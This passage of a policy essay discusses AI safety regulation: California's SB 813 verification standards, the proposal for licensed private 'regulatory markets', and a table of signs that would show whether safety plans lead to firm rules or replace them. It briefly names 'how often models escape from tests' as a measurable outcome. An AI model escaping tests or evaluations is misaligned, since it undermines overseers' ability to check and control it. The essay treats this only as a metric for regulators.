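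California took a step in this direction in 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which allows independent organisations to assess AI systems. The California Assembly's analysis of a verification bill that seems to be SB 813 describes a commission that would publish two sets of standards. Minimum standards would test whether a system meets California law, and advanced standards whether it does substantially better. For catastrophic risk, the minimum standards wouldn't add much by themselves, because SB 53 doesn't set a level of safety to test against.

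Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised on California's November report, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best technical methods of achieving them. For example, the government might say that a model must not enable an untrained person to break into a hospital's network. One regulator might rely on repeated tests, while another might require constant monitoring.

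Developers may choose whichever regulator is least demanding. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI makes this objection to Anthropic's draft bill, in which evaluators wouldn't need a licence. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government could take away a lenient regulator's licence, but it would first have to notice the leniency. That might take decades if the outcome regulators must achieve is "no catastrophe". The government would therefore need outcomes it can measure sooner, such as how often models escape from tests, and choosing those is much of the work of writing a standard.

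### What would favour each hypothesis?

The next few years should provide better evidence than the history of food and chemical regulation, because several legislatures will soon decide what to do with the plans they already require.

| Observation | What it would favour |
| --- | --- |
| California or New York sets minimum standards and bases them on frameworks, audits or incident reports | Stepping stone |
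| Courts expect every developer to have the safeguards that most developers' plans already include | Stepping stone |
| Developers that already have a safeguard lobby to make it compulsory, and succeed | Stepping stone |
| Legislators drop a firmer rule because "we already require safety frameworks" | Replacement |
| Courts accept that a developer took reasonable care because it followed its own plan | Replacement |
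| Congress requires plans but stops both states and federal agencies from setting standards | Replacement |
| States pass firmer rules after another disaster and make no use of the plans | Neither, since the disaster may have been enough |

A comparison with states that have no planning law would also help. If one of them adopted firm standards before California or New York did, that would show that plans aren't a necessary first step. But California, New York and Illinois were unusually willing to regulate AI. If they are also the first to adopt firm standards, that willingness could explain both the planning laws and the standards.
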